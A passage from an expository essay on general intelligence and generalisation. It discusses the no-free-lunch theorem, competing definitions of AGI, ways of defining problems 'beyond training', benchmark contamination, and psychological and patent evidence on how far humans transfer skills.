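Each rule, like any other possible rule, is right on four islands and wrong on four. Whatever the laboratory finds, exactly two islands fit the results, one where the white mushroom is edible and one where it is poisonous. The results are the same on both, so a rule gives the same answer on both and is right on only one. The laboratory can get four different pairs of results, so every rule is right on four of the eight islands. Testing only one mushroom doesn't change this, because each untested kind is still edible on half of the remaining islands.

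Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a similar example in which someone guesses each morning whether the day's porridge will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing from the days before. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

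Researchers often choose between algorithms by testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the theorem implies that keeping the one that does worst would work equally well on average over all possible problems.

### A world with regularities

Assuming that every labelling is equally likely means that nothing we have seen is evidence about anything we haven't, even though the assumption sounds like modest ignorance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years, which would be just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

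A little regularity makes some rules much more accurate than others. Suppose related mushrooms tend to be alike, so that the all-edible island and the all-poisonous island each have a 35% chance, and the other six have 5% each. "Same as brown" is now right 80% of the time, "opposite of brown" 20% and "always edible" 50%.

Wolpert assumes that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about real problems. His main conclusion is that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is given. He also warns that knowing the world has regularities isn't enough, because we have to know which ones. If related mushrooms tended to differ, "opposite of brown" would be the best of the three rules.

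People and machines seem to face a very special selection of problems. The Poggio Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that the functions worth learning are ones a computer can calculate efficiently, and that these break down into simple steps with only a few inputs each. A system can recognise a face, for example, by finding edges, combining them into eyes and a nose, and checking how those are arranged. Almost none of LeCun's functions of a million inputs have this kind of structure.

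A learner with the right prior could therefore be good at nearly every problem anyone will ever meet, even though it would do no better than chance on average over all possible problems. The theorem rules out a learner that is better than chance whatever the world is like, but Goertzel and Chollet don't require one. The theorem doesn't refute Legg and Hutter either, because their formula gives more weight to simple environments.

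Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, saying that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, since the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. It also assumes that each task needs its own share, but someone who has learned arithmetic can use it for payroll, cooking and physics without relearning it for each.

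### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think that a goal for AI research must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. They consider Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses a "well-educated adult" as the standard, inconsistent because it implies that people are general, which they think is false. They object to the definition in OpenAI's charter because measuring performance at most economically valuable work would take an ever-growing set of tests.

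They propose to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress towards it by how fast a system learns new skills.

The paper's title is a call for AI researchers to embrace specialisation, but its definition of SAI requires enormous breadth. The two are compatible because an SAI system must be able to become any kind of specialist but need not master everything at once. A good medical student, for example, could become a surgeon or a psychiatrist but would struggle to train as both at the same time.

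SAI therefore keeps most of the generalisation criterion. If Systems A and B had to learn the hedgerow job, the one that learned it faster would rank higher under SAI, and their equal records on the other 100 jobs wouldn't count. SAI also sets a higher standard than Goertzel does, since matching people isn't enough.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to the word "general" and to using human intelligence as the benchmark. They point out that systems can surpass people by playing against themselves, without imitating anyone. Their measure also lacks Chollet's correction for what a system already knows. Judged only by how fast it learns, a system would look highly adaptable if it had already learned a very similar task.

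They also leave "useful" undefined and say the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument. That is hard to accept, because the definition determines which tasks outside the human range a system has to learn. Nobody can test every useful task either, so SAI has a version of the problem that led them to reject OpenAI's definition.

### How much of the dispute is about words

In ordinary use, "general" means covering a wide range of the things that matter for some purpose. A general hospital, for example, is still general even though it doesn't treat horses. LeCun uses the word to mean something close to "universal", and in that sense he is right that no person or machine is general. Chollet already accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it is one only if "general" means "without limits".

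Critics of the term "general intelligence" argue that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think people are general may settle for copying people. That is a reasonable worry about what to build, but it doesn't affect the distinction between Deep Blue and a person, who can learn chess, draughts and payroll. If we gave up the word "general", we would still need a word for the person's intelligence, such as "adaptable".

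The psychologist Steven Pinker finds most accounts of AGI either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. That criticism applies to many press releases. He also says that no logician has worked out what general intelligence would ideally consist of, but Legg and Hutter's formula, whatever its faults, is an attempt to do so.

One disagreement that isn't about definitions is whether a single system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues say that an AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also fold laundry, because training on one task can make a system worse at another. They accept that training on one task can also improve performance on related ones, and that some large models avoid the conflict by sending different queries to different parts of the network. They count this as specialisation inside the model, but one could equally call the whole model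 a general system with specialised parts.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that LeCun and Hassabis, speaking separately in Davos, had both denied that language models were a path to human-level intelligence. But by May, according to The Decoder, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun said that current AI wasn't intelligent.

LeCun bases his pessimism partly on a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, its chance of getting n words right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is 37% for 100 words and about 0.004% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. Reasoning models often go back and fix their mistakes, so a single error need not ruin the answer. GPT-6 Astra also did well in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player must make many moves in a row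 and can recover from a bad one.

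## What it means for a problem to lie beyond training

Goertzel, Chollet and Hassabis all care about how a system handles problems beyond its training. They can disagree about how far beyond training a system must go, but the test is meaningless without a definition of "beyond training". Researchers have tried to define it by geometry, statistics and the structure of the problem.

A small example helps to compare these definitions. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 8,100 ways to add two of them. Suppose a teacher picks 2,000 of these sums at random and shows them to a learner with the answers. The learner then has to solve 47 + 38, which was not one of the 2,000, and 347 + 238.

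### The convex hull

Interpolation usually means estimating a value between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Mathematicians make this distinction exact with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

We can plot each sum as a dot, with the first number along one axis and the second up the other. A rubber band around the 2,000 training dots would enclose nearly all of the other 6,100, so 47 + 38 counts as interpolation and 347 + 238 as extrapolation, which seems right.

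It no longer seems right when the data have more dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour.

They rely on a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, a new point will probably land inside the hull only if the number of points already there is more than:

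2^(d/2) ÷ d

In 100 dimensions this is 2^50 ÷ 100, or about 11 trillion points. The number needed before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull is far higher, because the cited 1988 theorem is about how many points we can scatter before at least one of them is likely to fall inside the hull of the rest. Similarly, a group of 23 people probably includes two who share a birthday, but it takes 253 people to make it likely that one of them shares yours.

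Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, show that the threshold for a ball is roughly d^((d+1)/2). In 100 dimensions that is 10^101, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. If the points follow a bell curve in every dimension, the threshold is roughly e^(d/2), or 5 × 10^21 in 100 dimensions. Both formulas are exact only in the limit of very many dimensions, but correcting for a finite number of dimensions strengthens the case made by Balestriero and colleagues.

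The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. If we shrink a 100-dimensional ball's radius by 5%, the smaller ball has 0.95^100 of the original volume, or about 0.6%. A new point is therefore nearly always near the surface, where it sticks out past the others in some direction.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a network trained on photographs to turn each image into 512 numbers, then selected some of those numbers at random. With ten numbers, between 90% and 95% of new images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two collections of photographs, yet networks classify such images very well.

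Success at this kind of extrapolation does not show that neural networks pass the generalisation criterion, because if nearly every new input counts as extrapolation, so does a slightly different photograph of the same cat. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that, by this definition, high-dimensional learning requires extrapolation even when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases.

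Whether a sum counts as extrapolation also depends on how we represent the data. Instead of plotting 47 + 38 as a dot on paper, we could give each of its four digits a row of ten switches and turn on one switch in each row. Every sum is then a corner of a 40-dimensional cube. No corner lies between other corners, so all 6,100 unseen sums now count as extrapolation, although the learner and its training have not changed.

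Whether a test image lies inside the convex hull of the training images depends on how the images are represented. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this dependence to reach the opposite conclusion from Balestriero and colleagues. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity of 128 units in image classifiers into as few numbers as possible while keeping the classifiers' accuracy. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough, and most test images lay inside the hull when measured in those numbers.

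Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Closeness is a less useful guide for arithmetic. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, chose binary addition for their experiments because a small change in the inputs can change the digits of the answer sharply. In binary, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000, so the answers to the neighbouring sums 63 + 0 and 63 + 1 differ in every digit. A learner that blended the answers to nearby sums would fail, yet their small language model learned to add pairs it had not seen. They think it converted the symbols into quantities, added those and converted the result back, so that 63 and 64 were close together during the calculation.

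### A different distribution

Statisticians call a case out of distribution if it comes from a source with different probabilities from the one that supplied the training examples. Suppose a teacher trains a learner on two-digit sums, each equally likely to be picked. The sum 47 + 38 is in distribution even if the learner never saw it, because the teacher was as likely to pick it as any other. The sum 347 + 238 is out of distribution because the teacher could not have picked it.

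This definition works well when someone controls the data, but it covers very different kinds of change. Of the 8,100 sums, 45% require carrying a one from the units column. A learner who never carried would get about 55% on a random test and 0% on a test made up only of sums that need carrying. The second test changes the distribution, but every question in it could have come up in the lessons. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes another kind of change, in which the questions stay the same but the right answers change, as when people start using an insult as slang for something good.

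LLMs pose a bigger difficulty because nobody can say what their training distribution was. Internet text certainly includes sums of three-digit numbers and probably includes a few of twenty-digit numbers. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and most of them have probably never appeared in print. A missing pair is out of distribution if it could not have appeared, but not if it was only unlikely to, and we can't tell which from the text alone. We would have to assume a process that generated the text, and many different processes could have produced it.

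One way to know that a problem lies beyond a model's training is to control what the model is trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then testing it on stories in which some words have one typo each. Typos are new to that model, though any model trained on the internet would already have seen them.

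Familiar words can also carry an unfamiliar task. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave language models a table in which words stood for digits and signs, such as "what" for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8 and "France" for the plus sign. They then asked for the result of the calculation "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", which decodes to 34,825 + 6,071. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 sometimes answered questions of this kind instead of doing the sum, whereas the older GPT-4o always recognised that it had to add. The question about France is very common online, so a distribution over strings would class the central part of the problem as familiar, even though the task was unusual.

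*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that a language model in use faces people's goals and the scoring rule as well as the words of the prompt. These also change in response to the model, because users adapt their prompts to its answers. So the distribution the model faces in use is not fixed either.

### New instances, new combinations and new rules

A teacher would probably ignore both geometry and probability, and ask whether the problem needs a method the pupil hasn't been taught. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark based on this idea, and it adapts Boden's three kinds of creativity.

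| What is new | In the addition example | In OMEGA |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Taught two-digit sums; asked for 347 + 238 | Taught to count rectangles in an octagon; asked about a twelve-sided figure |
| The combination | Taught to add, and that an hour has 60 minutes; asked for 2 h 47 min + 3 h 38 min | Taught to find common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials; asked for the common factor of two polynomials |
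| The rule | Taught to add numbers one at a time; asked for 1 + 2 + … + 100 without doing 99 additions | Taught to count words by listing cases; asked for a total that is easier to find by counting too many and subtracting |

The quick way to add the numbers from 1 to 100 is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. This gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050.

These distinctions predicted which problems would be hard for a model. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding correct answers. On one type of logic puzzle, its score was 30% before training. Training raised the score by 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had practised and by 53 on harder puzzles of the same type. After learning two skills separately, the model mostly failed at problems that needed both. On most types of problem that called for a new strategy, its score stayed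 near zero, but on one type where it had done unusually well beforehand, training lowered its score.

But the strategies were new only relative to that last stage of training. One test equation needs a substitution that mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century and that may well have been in Qwen's earlier training data, so solving it would not have shown that the model invented anything. The top category is also blurred, as it was with Kekulé's benzene ring, because pairing the numbers from 1 to 100 is both a new rule for adding and a combination of adding, multiplying and rearranging.

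Whether a problem is a new instance of a familiar rule or needs a new rule depends on what the learner took from its lessons. 347 + 238 is a familiar kind of problem for a child who has learned to add column by column and carry, but not for one who has memorised a table of two-digit sums. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work in which a tiny network learned the column method, and other work in which large models that were good at ordinary sums did badly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found no single general method in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b as the numbers got longer. We can't tell from the training material alone whether a learner has picked up a general method or memorised answers.

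### Why examples never settle what comes next

The philosopher Saul Kripke described an operation he called "quus", which gives the same answers as "plus" for small numbers and 5 for everything else. If "small" means below 100, all 2,000 of the learner's two-digit examples fit both rules, even though "plus" gives 585 for 347 and 238 while "quus" gives 5. More two-digit examples would not help the learner choose between the rules, because both give the same answers for them.

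Kripke's puzzle is related to one by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green is equally good evidence that they are all grue. But if they are all grue, the first one examined after the date will be blue.

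Neither our language nor one with "grue" is simpler in itself, although "grue" looks artificial to us because its definition includes a date. Goodman argued this by adding "bleen", for things examined before the date and blue, or not so examined and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our word "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", and would say that our words are the ones whose definitions include a date.

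*The New Riddle of Induction*, an online essay, replies that there is a neutral point of view and that people can be fairly confident, though not certain, that they have it. This is partly right, since we can sort green stones from blue ones without knowing the date. But this counts in favour of "green" only for a learner who already thinks that rules without dates are more likely to hold. Goodman's own solution was that we prefer "green" because we have used it in so many earlier predictions, but that past use also comes from us and not from the emeralds.

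In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell applied this argument to machines. By "bias" he meant any reason for preferring one generalisation to another besides its agreement with the examples. A learner with no bias would treat every table of answers that matches the 2,000 sums as equally good, so it would have no reason to answer 47 + 38 with 85 rather than 612. It could only repeat what it had seen, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

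So any learner, human or machine, needs a prior to go beyond its experience, even to solve 47 + 38, which seemed to lie within the training data.

### Beyond training for whom

A prior that makes one step easy can make another impossible. Some early spam filters counted words and ignored their order. A learner that counted digits in the same way would treat 38 + 47 and 47 + 38 as the same question, so after seeing one it could answer the other without generalising. But it would also treat 74 + 83 as the same question, even though the answer is different. The small models in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) had no such assumption built in. They learned that order doesn't matter in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, but they needed between 10,000 and 20,000 examples.

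Whether a problem lies beyond training therefore depends on the learner's prior, its way of representing the problem and the examples it has seen. The more these leave the learner to work out, the further the problem lies beyond its training. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is an attempt to measure roughly this.

Whether a problem lies beyond training depends on what the learner was trained on, but once we know that, the question has a factual answer. If a learner has met only sums without carrying, for example, 47 + 38 will be a bigger step for it than 41 + 38, which needs no carrying.

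Every success on a new problem depends on suitable assumptions from earlier training, so the generalisation criterion cannot reasonably require a machine to succeed without them. A critic has a reasonable objection if the training supplied most of the particular answer, or if people can solve the same problem with less to go on. To make either claim, the critic has to know what the machine had already seen.

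### Contamination

If a test question was in an LLM's training data, the model may answer it correctly from memory alone. Developers usually check for this overlap, called contamination, by searching for matching strings. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training text for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and GPT-4's for matching stretches of 50 characters. A string search would find "47 + 38 = 85" but would miss the same sum in a story where Ann has 47 marbles and Bill gives her 38 more.

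Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such disguised copies in the training data of Olmo 3, which its makers publish. They used a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They compared the test questions with a 1% sample of the pretraining text and with all the data from later training, then used another language model to judge whether the closest matches were the same problem.

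They found at least one disguised copy for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces copies. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces copies and 0.6% of the MBPP copies. At least 49.5% of one logic test also appeared word for word in the training data, a failure the Olmo team has since corrected.

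There is no clear line between leaking a test's answers and teaching its subject. One broad definition of a copy of a test question includes any more general problem that covers the question, and anything that supplies the key idea. By that standard, a good explanation of carrying in addition would be close to a copy of every sum in an arithmetic textbook, and any pupil who had read it would count as contaminated, meaning already exposed to the test questions.

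Spiesberger and colleagues found a rough way to separate the two. They took MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and trained Olmo 3 on disguised copies of half the puzzles. Its accuracy rose to about 86% on that half, and rose just as much, from 66%, on the half it had not practised. On a different set of detective puzzles, its accuracy hardly changed. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model got better at MuSR without getting better at detection. However, Olmo scored close to chance on the detective puzzles both before and after training, which weakens the comparison. Training on disguised copies of the MBPP programming exercises raised its score on another programming test from 55% to 67%, so the gains are sometimes wider.

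A secret test set, like the one Chollet kept for ARC, prevents a model from memorising the answers. The MuSR result shows why that is only a partial protection. The unpractised half was in effect a secret test, and the model's score on it still went up by 20 points because the same recipe had produced both halves. In a more realistic trial, where copies of each practised puzzle made up only four in every 10,000 training examples, three models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than models trained without the copies. (For Olmo, part of the gap came from the comparison model getting worse.)

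Keeping test questions secret has other limits. An examiner testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers has to send the questions there. Developers who submit many versions and keep the best will gradually fit the test without reading it. Someone else may also have independently posted the same puzzle online years ago.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly and always reporting a second test from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the first score improves, the improvement is probably shallow. They also warn against reading their results as a debunking. Contamination means that some unknown part of a high score comes from practice on similar questions, but not necessarily all of it.

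## How far people generalise: evidence from experiments and from invention

The generalisation criterion requires a machine to cope with unfamiliar problems about as well as people do, so we need to know how well people do. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century. People are good at learning something new from a few examples if somebody shows them what to do, but surprisingly bad at noticing that something they already know would solve a different problem.

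### Practice at one task

Around 1900 many teachers believed that hard practice at one subject, such as Latin, strengthened the mind for all the others. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested the general idea on six people. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles of up to 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They improved a great deal over one or two thousand guesses. However, all but one of them improved less on other shapes than on shapes like the ones they had practised.

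Even among the rectangles, the skill spread unevenly. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. That gap could be luck, since there were just ten guesses at each size, but four of the six sets of results had far more such jumps than chance would produce.

In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every word that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and tested them on other kinds of words before and after the practice. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and a critic might describe a narrow AI system the same way.

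An experiment in which six people estimated areas is weak evidence for a theory of the mind. Thorndike and Woodworth also measured only how well people did at the second task. They acknowledged that practice might have helped people learn it faster, but they didn't test this, and speed of learning is what matters on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### The general and the tumour

A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

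Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave the tumour problem to 50 students, and only 8% found the solution. Other students first read about a general who must capture a fortress. Mines under the roads would blow up a large force but not a small one, so the general sends small groups down many roads at once. With the story in front of them and a suggestion that it might help, 76% of these students found at least part of the solution.

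Outside a laboratory, people have to think of the relevant story themselves. To test whether they would, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise three stories, including the one about the general, in what looked like a separate test of recall. A few minutes later the students got the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who weren't told this, only three (20%) did. Two of those three gave partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student in 15 noticed the connection.

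Both groups had remembered the general's story equally well, so the students without the hint had the knowledge they needed but didn't think to use it. Students did somewhat better in a later experiment with only one story to remember, where 43% found the solution before the hint and 76% had found it by the end. Of 22 students who worked out the general's plan for themselves and then heard that the first problem might help with the second, 13 still failed to solve the second.

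These experiments tested small groups of American students on a single medical problem, but the effect of the hint has held up. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that people did significantly better with a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest helping people by giving them several examples, so that they can form a general rule and apply that instead of any one story.

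The students had trouble noticing that an idea from warfare could help with a medical problem. Once they knew where to look, nearly all of them could apply it, even though the two fields are quite far apart. One sentence in the instructions raised the success rate from 20% to 92%, so no single figure describes how well people do at this problem.

### Chess, music and memory training

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. With the pieces scattered at random, the master did about as badly as the beginner.

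The master's excellent memory was evidently specific to chess. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, explain that strong players know tens of thousands of "chunks", meaningful arrangements of pieces, and that such specific knowledge is hardly any use elsewhere.

Chess players score higher than other people on tests of general mental ability, by about half a standard deviation (seven or eight IQ points). To find out whether chess makes people cleverer or clever people take up chess, Sala and Gobet pooled experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). They checked whether the children got better at other things, such as reasoning or school mathematics. Such improvement is called far transfer, as opposed to near transfer between similar tasks.

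| Training | All experiments | Compared with children given nothing special to do | Compared with children given another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported | 0.10 (one experiment) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so music lessons appeared to add the equivalent of almost four IQ points when the other children did nothing special, and less than half a point when they did something else new and interesting. Most of the apparent benefit therefore probably came from excitement and high expectations. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even compared with children who did another activity, so near transfer does occur.

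In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the existing meta-analyses, including studies of adults, older people, video games and exercise games. The far-transfer effect of memory training was initially 0.12, but fell to 0.01 when they kept only comparisons with groups that did another activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They call the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition".

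Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence against far transfer is. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, call it "crystal-clear", while another review, *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training*, calls the question "still hotly debated". In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis of music lessons by Sala and Gobet. They report that it had left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the children in the comparison groups. Their own analysis found a significant benefit from music. This objection may weaken the case against transfer from music lessons, but it doesn't apply to the results for memory training.

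The experiments tested whether training makes people better at *unrelated* tasks. People could fail at that and still be able to learn almost any task when they need to, so the results don't show that people are collections of narrow skills. For example, a chess master who takes a job in payroll gains nothing from knowing the Sicilian Defence, but can still learn payroll within a few months.

According to Sala and Gobet, people who excel at several things do so because they learn faster than others in every field. If that is right, people do have a general ability to learn, though chess lessons don't seem to improve it much.

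### Made-up words

The most encouraging evidence about people comes from experiments that teach them something new and ask them to use it straight away. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, invented a small language in which every phrase stands for a row of coloured circles. Four of its words each name a colour. Three others tell the reader what to do with the colours around them:

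| Word | What it does | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep | red, red, red |
| blicket | Puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after | dax kiki lug | blue, red |

Nobody told the participants these rules. They saw 14 examples: one for each colour word, two for each of the other words, and a few longer phrases. They then had to work out what ten new phrases meant. For instance, "dax fep kiki lug" would mean blue, red, red, red.

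People did very well after about 23 minutes with the language, getting the whole row right 80.7% of the time. Guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time for a row of two circles, and far less often for longer rows. When the answer was longer than any row in the examples, people still got 72.5% right.

Their mistakes also followed patterns. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, people had turned each word into exactly one circle, as if every word named a colour. When they went wrong with *kiki*, they often kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of such phrases without any examples, and 17 gave answers that fitted the same two habits and a third, giving different phrases different meanings. These habits look like a prior about how language works that helps people with most languages but misleads them in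 one that contains *kiki*.

The conditions were favourable. The examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people, excluded five who had failed attention checks, and dropped answers from any stage where a participant hadn't managed to reproduce the examples. These exclusions make sense for learning what attentive people can do, but they make the average higher than it would be for all 30.

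Lake and Baroni gave the same phrases to a small neural network.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with *kiki* that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's accuracy closely matched people's partly because Lake and Baroni had trained it to make human-like mistakes about as often as people do. In its best run, it got everything right when it gave the answer it rated most likely, but it had first practised on 100,000 similar small languages. It also failed completely at some standard tests with longer or more complicated sentences than it had trained on. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* acknowledges that the network's training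 does not automatically carry over to kinds of generalisation it has not practised.

The people had practised too, by speaking English all their lives, but they hadn't practised thousands of puzzles of this kind. In a later comparison, *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (2024), people and networks also learned the same invented languages. The more regular the language, the better the networks named scenes they had not seen before, and the more their answers resembled people's.

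### Patents as combinations of codes

Laboratory puzzles take minutes, whereas people who defend the generality of human intelligence are usually thinking of major inventions such as the steam engine. Researchers can use patent records to measure roughly how inventions differ from what came before.

The United States Patent and Trademark Office gives every patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. One of the about 161,000 codes, 505/160, is for using superconductors above a certain temperature in measuring or testing devices. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Hyejin Youn and colleagues treated each code as a building block and looked at the patents granted between 1790 and 2010.

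Youn and colleagues counted how often patents introduced a new set of codes. A patent with codes A and B, for example, adds nothing new by this count if an earlier patent had exactly those two. About 60% of patents introduced a new set, and about 40% reused an old one. Of all patents, 77% had at least two codes. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new sets kept appearing at the same rate. Youn and colleagues conclude that nearly all modern invention comes from combining existing technologies in new ways.

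*Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* sorts patents into four kinds of novelty and finds that entirely new technologies are rare. Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky report the same, but note that technology is hard to divide into countable units. Both studies rely on the Patent Office's codes, so any flaw in those codes would affect both.

Using patent codes to study how people invent has a serious problem. Examiners have to describe every invention in codes, and if two existing codes will do, they use those. The invention is then recorded as a combination, however the inventor arrived at it. Youn and colleagues compare the codes to words in a vocabulary, but people can express almost any new thought in existing words, so an invention described with existing codes may still contain a new idea.

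The 60% figure includes patents with a single new code as well as new pairings of old codes, because both count as new sets. This matters little after 1870, when new codes were rare, but in the early decades almost every patent introduced a new technology.

Inventions also don't always combine distant technologies. Roughly half of recent patents with several codes draw all of them from one broad class of technology. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, the gene-splicing technique that made modern biotechnology possible, has 24 codes, 20 of which belong to the same class.

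When examiners create a code, they add it to older patents that used the same technology. This keeps the record consistent, but a new technology appears in the record only once an examiner recognises that it is new. A 2009 patent that opened a new field might have carried only old codes for years. Such delays could hide some recent novelty, but they can hardly explain a slowdown that began in the nineteenth century.

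The patent record is better evidence about how inventors search, and it shows that they stay close to what has worked before. They repeat an earlier set of codes 40% of the time. If they picked sets at random, they would almost never repeat one, because there are vastly more possible sets than anybody has used.

### Unusual pairs of journals

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) used the references in 17.9 million papers to measure how unusual each paper's combination of sources was.

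Researchers took every pair of references in each paper, noted which two journals the pair came from, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all the papers published in the same year. They then used a computer to shuffle the citations between papers, keeping the number that each paper gave and received. A pair of journals is conventional if it occurs more often in the real papers than in the shuffled versions, and unusual if less often. In 1980, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and together with *Life Sciences* much less often.

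Most papers were very conventional. Only about 41% had unusual pairs making up at least a tenth of the total. Uzzi and colleagues then looked at which papers became hits, meaning the 5% with the most citations eight years later.

| Typical pair of journals | A tenth or more of the pairs unusual | Fewer unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | 9.11% became hits | 5.82% |
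| Less conventional than in most papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers combined a great deal of familiar material with a little that was out of place. This fits the idea that good researchers make well-chosen new combinations. But the method, like the patent codes, can detect only combinations. A paper can cite only work that already exists, so every paper with references will look like a combination of earlier work. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity had no references, so the method couldn't have scored it.

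Reference lists also record how scientists presented an idea, which may not be how they found it. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented the laws of gravitation using traditional geometry, although his newly developed calculus had been important in reaching them. A reader of the published book would have thought the work more conventional than it was.

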